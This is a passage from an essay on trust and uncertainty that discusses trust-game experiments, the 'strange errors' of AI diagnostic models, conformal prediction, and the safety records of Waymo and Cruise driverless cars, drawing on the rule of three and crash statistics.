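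Even if that last claim is true, it supports the requirement no better than Simmel's account did, because a truster who knows that 80% of partners are fair still doesn't know whether hers is. The claim shows at most that trust needs some chance of being let down, which Gambetta and Coleman could accept. To support the requirement, Krueger and colleagues would have to show that trust also disappears when a person learns the odds but not the outcome.

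Their main proposal, which doesn't depend on this claim, is a list of ten heuristics, or simple rules, that people can use when they have little or no information about a partner. One is blind trust, in which a person trusts without looking for information and may even prefer not to have it. Another is to send everything or nothing, because partners tend to return more than the truster sent only if she sent everything. People can also copy their friends or the majority, or consider how trusting someone will affect their reputation.

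Krueger and colleagues describe a heuristic they call social projection, in which a truster asks what she would do in her partner's place and expects the same of him. The 2019 experiment in Rotterdam supports this. People who chose the even split as partners thought others were most likely to choose it too, while those who chose selfishly expected others to be selfish. Most partners were selfish, so the selfish people's expectations were the most accurate and projection misled the fair people. Krueger and colleagues still argue that projection does better than tossing a coin.

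Another heuristic is to trust in order to learn. Someone who trusts finds out whether her partner was fair, while someone who refuses usually learns nothing and can stay wrongly suspicious for years. If many people trust for this reason, they will gradually collect enough evidence to estimate the odds, and it would be strange if their trust had to end then.

Blind trust best fits the uncalculated-reliance version of the requirement, because a person who trusts blindly doesn't consult the odds even if she could. Someone who uses social projection roughly estimates the odds, which is closer to what Knight's manufacturer does when he considers enlarging his factory. All the heuristics remain usable once somebody publishes the statistics, so they don't support the impossibility version. They show how people can trust without knowing the odds, which doesn't rule out trusting when they do know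 them.

### Usual and necessary conditions

The experiments do support the claim that decisions to trust usually involve ambiguity. People seldom have reliable figures for how likely a stranger is to be honest, and in the Rotterdam experiment, their attitudes to that ambiguity helped predict who would trust. A theory in which every truster knows the odds will therefore be wrong about some people's choices.

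The results don't show that trust requires ambiguity, because every truster in an ordinary trust game faces it and we can't see what would happen without it. The fact that ambiguity discourages some people from trusting doesn't settle the question either. Danger discourages people from acts of courage, yet courage requires danger, and someone who thinks trust requires uncertainty can say the same about trust.

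Telling people the odds doesn't settle the question either. They still hand over money, sometimes more than when the odds are unknown, but the defender can call this betting rather than trust, and the amount doesn't show which it is. An experimenter would have to measure resentment instead. She could tell trusters that they have an 80% chance of a fair partner, ask whether they are counting on him, and then let those who lose pay a small sum to reduce his earnings. She could compare them with trusters who didn't know the odds and with people who lost the same amount in a lottery.

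It would be strong evidence against the ignorance version if players who knew the odds resented a selfish partner as much as those who did not, and the best evidence so far for it if only those who had not known felt wronged. Cohen would also want the partners to make a promise, because for him trust is reliance on a commitment, and the partners in these experiments have made none. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that the usual game leaves out assurances and repeated dealings, and that betrayal hurts more after a promise. Adding a promise would make the game more like the Hambros loan, except that an experimenter could state the odds, which the bank never had.

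## A diagnostic model with fewer but stranger errors than a doctor

In most trust games, nobody can tell the truster how likely her partner is to be fair. A hospital, however, can count how often a diagnostic model is right, and the model may be right more often than a doctor. In *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023) imagine an oncologist who judges a cancer patient eligible for chemotherapy and a model that classifies her as ineligible from the same data. Experience suggests that the oncologist gets 950 of 1,000 such judgements right and the model 990.

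Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that the patient needs to know what the errors are like, as well as that 99% is better than 95%. If they are right, these figures only look like known odds, because someone can know how often a thing fails and still be unable to calculate what she risks by relying on it.

### Believing the better record

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. On this theory, which the American philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, the patient should believe the model. But the chance that the model is right about her may be less than 99%, because the doctor's disagreement is also evidence. The question has only two answers, so one of them is right. If their errors are independent, then in 1,000 cases the doctor alone will be wrong about 49.5 times and the model alone about 9.5 times. The model is therefore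 right in about 84% of their disagreements, which is still a good reason to accept its answer.

Nobody can check every step of a large computation, so it is unclear how anyone can be justified in believing the result. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) addressed this problem with a version of Goldman's theory that they called computational reliabilism. On this view, a researcher is justified in believing a computer simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, and four kinds of grounds can show that it is. Researchers can verify that the program solves its equations correctly and validate its results against measurements. They can test whether models built on different assumptions give the same answer. They can consult the history of similar simulations, including the failures. They can also consult experts, though Durán and Formanek consider expert judgement rather weak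 by itself. Each of these grounds must itself be reliable, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain ends.

Durán has since extended the theory from simulations to algorithms in general. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) develops a related reliabilism for machine learning, modelled on the standards a treatment must meet to get from the laboratory to the clinic. The comparison has some appeal, since doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

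A computational reliabilist would therefore want to know more than the two scores, partly because scores depend on which patients they cover. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 patients were over 80, and that the model made eight of its ten errors among them while the oncologist made only five of his fifty. For an 85-year-old, the doctor has the better record, by 95% to 92%. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, makes this objection to the advice that a doctor should defer to whichever of the two is more reliable. The answer can differ for the whole population, a local community or people with a particular disease, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one of these groups. This is the reference class problem that the climber faced with her old rope. Hatherley adds that claims of models outperforming experts have typically turned out to be exaggerated or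 misleading. The figure of 990 is thus a generous assumption, but the argument about strange errors is meant to work even if it is true.

### Roger and the hippopotamus

In a 2020 talk, the philosopher Paul Humphreys described a man called Roger who labels photographs of cubes. Roger is almost always right, so anyone watching would conclude that he can recognize cubes. Then he looks at a clear picture of a cube and calls it a hippopotamus. Humphreys thought that an error like this should shake our confidence that Roger knew what he was talking about, even though it hardly changes his accuracy. He concluded that reliabilism, as philosophers usually understand it, is the wrong standard for neural networks. Durán (2025) reports in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* that Humphreys held that a single error of this kind can be enough reason to stop regarding an algorithm as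 reliable.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs call such mistakes strange errors and define them by two conditions. The first, subtlety, is that the error results from a change in the input that people do not notice or would think irrelevant to the task. The second, radicality, is that people who knew the truth would find the answer radically wrong. In the best-known example, from 2014, researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked the same, and an image classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. Such errors also occur without deliberate alteration. The ImageNet-A collection consists of unaltered photographs that researchers picked by hand because classifiers mislabelled them so badly.

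Rathkopf and Heinrichs trace strange errors to a difference in how people and models arrange the possible answers. People see an elephant as similar to a hippopotamus, and a cube as similar to neither. A model may have learned an arrangement in which "hippopotamus" is the second most probable label for some picture of a cube.

An error profile counts errors without distinguishing between them. This does little harm when the errors are a person's. A patient who hears that her doctor is wrong in 50 cases out of 1,000 can imagine most of those cases, because she makes similar mistakes herself, such as overlooking a faint shadow or confusing two similar diseases. She cannot use her own mistakes to imagine the model's ten errors. Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that anyone who interprets the two counts the same way assumes that models make human mistakes.

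It is less clear that Roger refutes reliabilism. His hippopotamus answer is already counted among his errors, and if he is right about 990 cubes in 1,000, his next answer has a 99% chance of being right, whatever he says in the other ten cases. The error is more worrying as evidence about how he gets the right answers. Durán discusses a classifier that seemed to tell huskies from wolves but relied on the snow in the background of the pictures. If Roger also relies on something other than shape, he will stay accurate only as long as new photographs resemble the old ones. The hippopotamus answer would then be a reason to doubt that his past accuracy will continue.

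Durán defends reliabilism by first setting aside random errors, such as a fault in a single run of a program. He proposes rerunning the algorithm under similar conditions. If the same serious error recurs, it is very unlikely to be bad luck and is probably systematic. But a trained image classifier normally gives the same output for the same image, so nearly every strange error would count as systematic on this test.

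Durán's advice on systematic errors depends on their cause. When people began wearing masks during the pandemic, users of a face recognition system could suspend belief in its reliability until the masks came off or someone improved the system. This is sensible, but it works only if someone has identified masks as the problem, and the trigger of a strange error is by definition hard to identify. Durán's objection to Humphreys is stronger. Every algorithm makes errors, some of them serious, so anyone who gives up on an algorithm after one serious error is demanding more than any theory of justification can provide.

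### Strange errors in medicine

The oncologist example has a flaw that Rathkopf and Heinrichs come close to admitting. They doubt that an answer can be radically wrong when there are only two options, and here the only options are "eligible" and "ineligible". Strange errors need many possible answers. Their better example is a model that sorts brain scans into hundreds of conditions and labels a tumour as meningitis because of some inscrutable pattern in the scan. The figures of 950 and 990 are more instructive if we apply them to a doctor and a model doing work like this.

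Some evidence of strange errors in medicine comes from generated images. Rathkopf (2025), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, cites a 2021 finding that image-generating models had added a fracture-like line to an unbroken bone and a lesion to healthy tissue. He argues that such errors are inevitable because a model that produces anything as complex as an image has to go beyond its training data. They are also hard to spot because each part of the image looks plausible. These models don't make diagnoses, but a doctor who reads their images could easily make a wrong one.

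*The challenge of uncertainty quantification of large language models in medicine* (Atf, Safavi-Naini and colleagues, 2025) reports that slight changes in a language model's settings or in the wording of a question can change the model's answer. This meets the condition of subtlety but not necessarily that of radicality, since the new answer may be only a little worse than the old one, or better.

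Durán describes a case that seems to meet both. NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a woman named Kathryn as a drug user who shopped around for supplies, because the records listed her pets' medicines under her name. Most people would think a pet's medicine irrelevant to whether its owner misuses drugs, and the label was badly wrong. Yet this error, like some others, stops seeming strange once someone finds the cause, and a designer could have anticipated it. Cases like these show that medical systems can fail in strange ways, but not how often they do.

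### Putting a price on strange errors

A hospital could allow for strange errors by giving them a higher cost. Let an ordinary error cost 1 and a strange error cost C, and let s be the share of the model's errors that are strange. If all the doctor's errors are ordinary, his 50 errors in 1,000 cases cost 50. The model's ten errors cost

10 × [(1 − s) + sC] = 10 × [1 + s(C − 1)]

The model is the better choice as long as this is below 50, which means that s(C − 1) must be below 4.

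| Share of the model's errors that are strange (s) | The model is better if a strange error costs less than |
|---|---|
| 1% | 401 |
| 10% | 41 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 100% | 5 |

If a tenth of the model's errors are strange and each does as much harm as 20 ordinary ones, its errors do as much harm in total as 29 ordinary ones, and the hospital should prefer the model. Strange errors alone therefore don't prevent the hospital from calculating the risk. If it knows what share of errors are strange and how much harm each does, it can treat them as a predictable loss, as Knight's champagne maker treated burst bottles.

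Both s and C are difficult to estimate. If the model makes ten errors in 1,000 cases and s is 10%, only one error is strange, and an estimate of s based on one event could easily be far too high or too low. C is even harder to estimate because it is an average over all the strange errors the model will make, including kinds that nobody has seen. How strange an error looks also doesn't determine how much harm it does. Labelling a cube as a hippopotamus may harm nobody. Confusing a stroke caused by a clot with one caused by bleeding is a mistake a doctor might well make, but it can be fatal because a drug that dissolves clots can save a patient with the first and kill a patient with the second.

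Someone who relies on the model may know that it fails once in 100 cases but not what a failure will be like. A player drawing from Ellsberg's urn is in almost the reverse position, because she knows what she can win but not her chance of winning it. Coleman's rule for the bank loan requires knowing both the chances and the stakes, because it compares the odds of repayment with the ratio of loss to gain. The patient knows her chance of being let down, but she still faces uncertainty she can't calculate, because the evidence doesn't show which outcomes are possible.

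A defender of the uncertainty requirement could extend it to cover the patient by saying that trust needs either the chance or the size of the loss to be incalculable. Oddly, the patient could then still trust the model, while her reliance on a doctor who makes familiar mistakes at a known rate would be a bet rather than trust.

### Choosing within a range

Suppose the hospital's experts can agree only that between 5% and 30% of the model's errors are strange, and that a strange error does 5 to 50 times as much harm as an ordinary one. Per 1,000 cases, the model's errors would then do as much harm as 12 to 157 ordinary errors, compared with 50 for the doctor's.

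A Bayesian would average over the range. If every share and every cost within it is equally likely, and the two are independent, the model's expected cost is about 56 and the doctor is slightly better. But it may seem more natural to give each doubling of the cost the same weight, so that a cost between 5 and 10 is as likely as one between 25 and 50. The model's expected cost is then about 42, and the model is better. The decision therefore depends on the choice of weighting, and the experts' evidence doesn't favour either one.

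Preparing for the worst case avoids this problem and favors the doctor, since 157 is more than 50. But the answer then depends entirely on the upper limits, which are often the least well-supported numbers. Ellsberg's rule takes a weighted average of a best guess and the worst case. With a best guess of 42, the hospital would choose the model only if it gave that guess a weight above about 93%.

The hospital can also change the options by having a clinician review the model's output. Suppose she corrects 80% of the strange errors and none of the ordinary ones, but overrules ten correct answers in every 1,000, each counting as a loss of 1.

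| Cost of errors per 1,000 cases | Best case | Average, all costs equally likely | Average, equal weight for each doubling | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Model alone | 12 | 56 | 42 | 157 |
| Model, with a reviewer who corrects 80% of strange errors | 20 | 28 | 25 | 47 |
| Model, with a reviewer who corrects 50% of strange errors | 21 | 42 | 35 | 92 |

A careful reviewer makes the choice of rule much less important, because the model with her corrections does less harm than the doctor on both averages and in the worst case. This comparison does not count her time. If a reviewer corrects only half of the strange errors, the model still does less harm than the doctor on average, but more in the worst case. She would need to correct at least 78% of them for the model to do better there too. If a strange error could do as much harm as 200 ordinary ones,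 the worst case would rise to 137 even with the careful reviewer.

Reviewers probably can't correct so many strange errors. A strange error looks radically wrong to someone who knows the correct diagnosis, but the reviewer doesn't know it yet, and meningitis is a reasonable diagnosis for a patient with a headache. She also can't question the model about its reasoning, as she could a colleague. If a tenth of the errors are strange, she will see one in every 1,000 cases, after hundreds of correct answers that encourage her to stop checking. In Nguyen's terms, trusting the model would mean no longer questioning it, so she is useful only if she doesn't trust it. Durán accepts that checking every output would defeat the purpose of using an algorithm and recommends extra scrutiny for critical outputs, such as one that labels a patient as misusing drugs.

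### A set of diagnoses instead of one

The software can instead list several diagnoses when a single one would be too uncertain. Conformal prediction, which the mathematician Vladimir Vovk and his colleagues began developing in the late 1990s, produces a set of answers that contains the correct one in a chosen share of cases, say 95%. It works with any model that scores the possible answers, even if nobody understands how the model produces those scores.

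A hypothetical hospital has a model that assigns a probability to each of several hundred neurological conditions. The hospital takes 999 past patients whose diagnoses doctors have confirmed and whose scans were not used to train the model. For each patient, it subtracts the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis from 1. A patient whose true diagnosis got 70% has a score of 0.30, and one whose true diagnosis got 2% has a score of 0.98, so higher scores mean worse predictions. The hospital sorts the scores from lowest to highest and notes the 950th, which in this example is 0.92.

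A new patient arrives, and the model gives 70% to meningitis, 15% to a brain tumour, 9% to migraine, 4% to an abscess and the rest to other conditions. The software keeps every diagnosis with a score of 0.92 or less, which means a probability of at least 8%, so her set contains meningitis, brain tumour and migraine.

The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. If the new patient is like the other 999, the score of her true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950, in which case the set includes the true diagnosis. The argument requires the patients to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the old and new cases would not change the probabilities. The model's own percentages do not have to be accurate, but if they are poor, the sets become larger.

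The 95% is an average over patients. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 patients have common conditions, and that the set contains the true diagnosis for 99% of them. The other 100 have rare conditions, and the set contains the true diagnosis for only 59% of them. The set is then right for 891 + 59 = 950 patients, so the guarantee holds. But a patient with a rare condition has a much lower chance than 95%, and she can't know that she belongs to that group before she is diagnosed.

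The guarantee also doesn't rule out strange errors. If the model gives 98% to meningitis for a patient with a tumour, her set contains only meningitis. She is one of the 5% whose sets omit the true diagnosis, but her set looks like that of a patient with an easy diagnosis. The guarantee is a kind of error profile, since it covers how often the sets are wrong but not what those errors are like. If the model's first choice is already right in 99% of cases, a 95% guarantee is also weaker than the accuracy the hospital already has, and it would need something like 99.5%.

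### When the patients change

Exchangeability fails when the cases a model is used on differ from those the hospital tested it on. Hatherley gives three examples of this kind of distribution shift. A hospital may replace its records software, so the same information arrives in a different format. Wealthier people may move into a poor district and bring different patterns of disease. A celebrity may announce that she has a rare condition, and many more people may then ask their doctors about it.

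Suppose that patients with rare conditions rise from a tenth of the hospital's cases to four tenths, and that the sets include the true diagnosis as often as before within each group. The sets then include it in 0.6 × 99% + 0.4 × 59% of all cases, or 83%, while the stated rate is still 95%. The hospital can correct the threshold if it knows how the mix has changed, or if it collects enough newly confirmed diagnoses. Until then, it has a precise but incorrect figure. Knight's insurer had the same difficulty in principle, since his count of fires was useful only while new buildings resembled the old ones.

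The usual remedy for distribution shift is to update the model, but the record of 990 correct answers describes only the version that produced them. Hatherley points out that after an update the same inputs can produce a different diagnosis, with no guarantee that the newer one is right. If two hospitals update their copies on local data, a doctor who works at both may get different answers for identical patients. Doctors gradually learn when to rely on a model, and updates can disrupt that learning. Hatherley cites research in which the accuracy of people working with a model fell sharply after an update and recovered only as they got used to the new version. He calls users' inability to see how or why an update changed a system "update opacity".

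### A limit on strangeness

Humphreys suggested amending reliabilism to deal directly with strange errors. Scientists would use people's judgements of similarity to construct a measure of how far apart two answers are. They would then set a maximum distance, δ, and count a model as reliable only if no possible input leads it to an answer more than δ from the truth. Rathkopf and Heinrichs consider turning this into a rule that hospitals could use only models that meet the limit.

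They raise two objections. Nobody can be certain that a model meets the limit, because the limit covers every possible input and testers see only some of them. Testers can say at most that no answer has exceeded it so far, and developers who test their models thoroughly can already say that. Following the rule would also mean rejecting accurate models with a few strange errors in favour of less accurate ones with none. If a tenth of a model's errors are strange and each of those does 20 units of harm, the rule could reject a model whose errors do 29 units of harm in total in favour of a doctor whose errors do 50. If each strange error did 60 units of harm, the model's total would be 69 and the rule would lead to the right choice. Humphreys's limit is therefore a way of preparing for the worst case, and makes sense only where strange errors are extremely harmful.

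Similarity is also a poor guide to how harmful an error would be. The two kinds of stroke might be well within δ of each other, but confusing them could be fatal.

Rathkopf's later work suggests a more modest safeguard. He argues that the procedure in which scientists use a model has to be reliable as a whole, including their checks on the model's output. They can use what they already know about the subject to discard or qualify answers that are probably wrong, without showing that the model never produces any. A hospital could similarly reject a diagnosis that a blood test rules out. Rathkopf thinks this works only where knowledge of the subject is mature. Even there, it would miss some strange errors, and a false diagnosis of meningitis would be harder to catch than an answer of "hippopotamus".

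### Harm that nobody could foresee

If a strange error does get through and harms a patient, it may be hard to find anyone to blame. Rathkopf and Heinrichs assume that people are blameworthy for a harm only if they were aware that their actions would probably cause it. Ignorance is not always an excuse, since a surgeon who doesn't know about a patient's allergy is to blame for his ignorance if he should have read her notes and didn't. Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that engineers, by contrast, have no way to find out what strange errors will be like until someone develops a general theory of when models make them.

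Engineers are still to blame for ordinary errors that proper testing would have revealed. They also know that strange errors happen, even if they can't predict any particular one, and Rathkopf and Heinrichs hold them responsible for taking that into account. Doctors and hospitals have similar duties. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that responsible users of a computational system cannot just assume that its results are correct, because an error could have serious moral and legal consequences. Rathkopf and Heinrichs think that patients may need to be told about strange errors before they consent to treatment, and that anyone who conceals the problem is to blame for the harm that follows. A hospital that lets a model make the final decision about chemotherapy, without reviewing the decision or warning patients, is taking a chance with them even if it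 could not have predicted the particular mistake.

Several organisations may also share the work. One company trains a general model, another group adapts it to medicine and a hospital installs it, so each can blame the others for an error. Putting a clinician in charge gives the patient someone to hold responsible, but the clinician may understand the model no better than the patient does. According to Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, philosophers who write about trust between scientists usually accept reliance on an instrument that its users don't understand, provided that somebody else understands it, takes responsibility for it and can be trusted. Koskinen argues that many AI systems don't meet these conditions, because no one can fully grasp how they reach their results.

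Rathkopf and Heinrichs therefore recommend compensating patients without having to find a culprit, alongside efforts to hold careless people liable. Tigard (2019), in *But it’s not my fault*, mentions a proposal by McMahon, Buyx and Prainsack for "harm mitigation bodies", where patients and families could seek financial support or learn how the harm happened. Such a body could help the patient with the mislabelled tumour without deciding whether anyone had been negligent. It could not satisfy a wish to see somebody punished, and Rathkopf and Heinrichs think people may have to give up some of that wish as they learn to live with these systems.

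That blame is hard to assign also affects the test for trust used in the earlier cases, which was whether a person would feel wronged or merely unlucky if let down. Kathryn could reasonably feel wronged, because a designer could have thought of pets and a doctor could have checked her history. A patient harmed by a strange error after thorough testing and an honest warning has had terrible luck, but it is hard to say who wronged her.

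A patient has less reason to feel wronged by a strange error when everybody shared her uncertainty. The people who built and installed the model were as ignorant of the error as she was, whereas a friend who betrays someone knows what he is doing. This difference weakens a reply open to defenders of the uncertainty requirement, that the worst betrayals are the ones nobody saw coming. It also counts against the impossibility version of the requirement, on which people can trust only when nobody could have known the odds.

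## A driverless fleet, and how much testing turns uncertainty into risk

A fleet of driverless taxis builds up a much longer record than the hospital's model, which had 1,000 cases with perhaps one strange error among them. By the end of June 2026, the cars of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas. Their software depends on machine learning, and few such systems have so long a public record.

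If the fleet's record is enough to calculate the odds of failure, it counts against the impossibility version of the uncertainty requirement. Passengers who know those odds and still trust the cars would count against the ignorance version. But a record can establish the odds of one kind of failure while providing almost no evidence about another.

### The rule of three

Suppose a car has the same small chance F of causing a death in every mile, and what happens in one mile doesn't affect any other. The chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − F, so the chance of driving n miles without one is

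(1 − F)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nF)

After n miles without a death, a tester can ask how large F could be before such a clean record became surprising. If she counts anything with a chance below 5% as surprising, she sets e^(−nF) equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives nF = 2.996, or roughly 3, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is

F = 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 1 in 100. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but a rate above 1 in 100 would probably have produced a failure by then.

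In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars. At the time, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars did no worse, a company would need to drive them about 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 0.0000000109). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. With one death, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles, and with two, to about 578 million.

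Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a given limit. To estimate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%, a company would have to wait for about 96 deaths, and the same hundred cars would need to drive 8.8 billion miles over 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before selling them. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they thought a few million miles might be enough to demonstrate acceptable injury rates.

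### Injuries and airbags

At the time, Google's test fleet, which later became Waymo, had driven 1.3 million miles. Waymo now compares its number of crashes with an estimate of the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts in the table follow from its published percentages.

| Outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
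|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The ranges come from the usual formula for rare, independent events. They treat the human figures as exact, which makes them too narrow.

Waymo's own researchers developed the method and published it in peer-reviewed papers, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The crash counts come from reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, requires from every operator, so outsiders can check the counts.

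The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, 64 of Waymo's crashes met this standard, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06 per million miles, which gives a ratio of 0.32 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with nonfatal injuries, the ratio was 0.19 (interval 0.11 to 0.32).

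They could calculate these rates only because Waymo voluntarily discloses its mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that other companies do not disclose theirs, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates per mile.

### Which human drivers

The reduction also depends on which human drivers are in the comparison, which is the climber's reference class problem again. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, about five times the 1.27 that Teoh and colleagues use. Waymo gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars do most of their driving, and it adjusts for unreported injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues use police-reported crashes across the whole urban area.

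The result still holds. Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million of its own miles in San Francisco, including any in which somebody only alleges an injury. That rate is 47% lower than even the low human benchmark of 1.27, although comparing such a broad count with the low benchmark is unfair to Waymo.

An empty car also has no occupants to injure, and about half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample of driverless crashes were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint covering every operator that reports to NHTSA, found that 28% of the more severe driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of similar crashes among human drivers. The share was 44% among driverless cars with people inside, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags open whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as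 injury crashes.

Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) objects in its title to comparing Waymo with average drivers. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it does not make a car safe. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles also compared Waymo with a somewhat stricter benchmark, drivers of the latest cars, though they are not necessarily better drivers. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars.

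Nessen (2026), in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*, reported on a New York study which found that Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury was one and a half times that of the city's for-hire drivers. The researchers later retracted the comparison because of discrepancies in the city's data. The comparison was already weak because it rested on three Waymo crashes and 16 for-hire ones. With only three crashes, Waymo's true rate could easily be a fifth of the observed rate or nearly three times as high, so the data were compatible with a ratio anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4. Open Plans, one of the groups behind the study, had admitted in its summary, *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*, that Waymo's limited mileage made a firm conclusion difficult.

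### Deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because, it says, it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Its mileage has almost reached Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that figure assumes a record without deaths, and people have died in crashes involving Waymo cars. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of vehicles waiting at a light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and a second driver then hit and killed him. It would be hard to blame Waymo for either death, but the human figures also include drivers who were not to blame.

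The national death rate is also an imperfect benchmark, because it covers roads of every kind. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it at between 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. On the city streets that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, 50 million miles would produce 1.1 fatal crashes on average, and a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a one-in-three chance of having none. Waymo's record without deaths up to the end of 2024 was therefore weak evidence that its fleet was safer than human drivers.

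Over 271.3 million miles, the same rate would produce about six fatal crashes. If the two in 2025 were the only ones, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had two or fewer about 6% of the time. That narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and one more fatal crash would put the result well outside it. The record suggests that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, but it is not yet long enough to establish the rate precisely.

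### What the rate assumes

All these figures depend on the assumptions behind the rule of three. The software has to stay the same, or at least get no worse. The roads, weather and traffic have to resemble those in the record. Failures also have to be independent, meaning that one does not make another more likely.

Waymo pools all its software releases in one record. It had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, so it added about 100 million in the next six months, or 17 million a month. If it replaced its software every month and each version were judged only on its own miles, a month without a death would show only that the death rate was below about 18 per 100 million miles, 16 times the rate Kalra and Paddock used as their benchmark. Pooling makes sense if each release is at least as safe as the one before. Waymo tests new releases before using them on the road, but its claim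 about the current cars then rests on those tests as well as on the miles driven.

Conditions can change without anyone deciding to change them. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in cities with little snow. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes how, one morning in October 2025, a routing error sent a car not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. The car stopped in the right-hand lane. A driver trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet.

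Nothing seems to have touched the Waymo in this crash. Waymo's comparison with human drivers includes only crashes in which another vehicle, person or object makes contact with the Waymo, because police data leave out vehicles that weren't hit. This rule makes the comparison fairer, but it also excludes crashes like this one, which began with Waymo's mistake.

A single crash can add two events to Waymo's count, and those events are not independent. *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) describes a collision that November involving two Waymo cars, which left one person with life-threatening injuries. Police were still investigating, and the report does not say who caused it. Because Waymo counts vehicles rather than crashes, the collision would raise the total from three to five if the injury met the company's definition of serious.

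### A pedestrian, a school bus and a power cut

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car was supposed to pull over after a side impact, so it drove on for about 20 feet with the woman underneath. A human driver might also have hit her, but would have been very unlikely to drive on knowing she was there. Teoh and colleagues cite this as one of two crashes that were enough to shut down driverless programmes.

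In a crash rate, this counts as one crash, whatever the car does afterwards. When Cruise recalled the software, it estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about five million miles without a driver. By the rule of three, five million miles without a failure rule out only failures that happen more often than about once in 1.7 million miles. The cars could easily have had this defect and still had an excellent record until the day before the crash.

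The case also shows how much a record depends on whoever keeps it. Cruise's first reports to the regulator left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report. Anyone who relied on Cruise's figures was like the player who has only somebody's word that the urn holds 30 red balls. Operators also write the crash descriptions that researchers use. Jang had a language model read these descriptions and decide which vehicle had struck the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car did the striking in 26 crashes. The model identified only seven of them, apparently because it followed the operator's framing.

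Waymo's failures to stop for school buses did not show up in its crash rate. American drivers must stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had passed stopped buses 19 times, including at least five times after the company told the district it had updated the software. In December Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars. Nobody was hurt, so counts of injuries and airbag deployments would have been the same if the cars had stopped every time.

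These errors were not independent either. The 3,000 cars shared their software, so one car's mistake was evidence about all of them, whereas we learn little about other human drivers when one of them passes a school bus. Shared software also means that a single update can correct every car, but the five later incidents suggest that Waymo's first update did not work.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a request for a remote worker to confirm what its sensors detect. So many requests came in at once that they piled up, cars stood still at junctions, and Waymo suspended its service. The company said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

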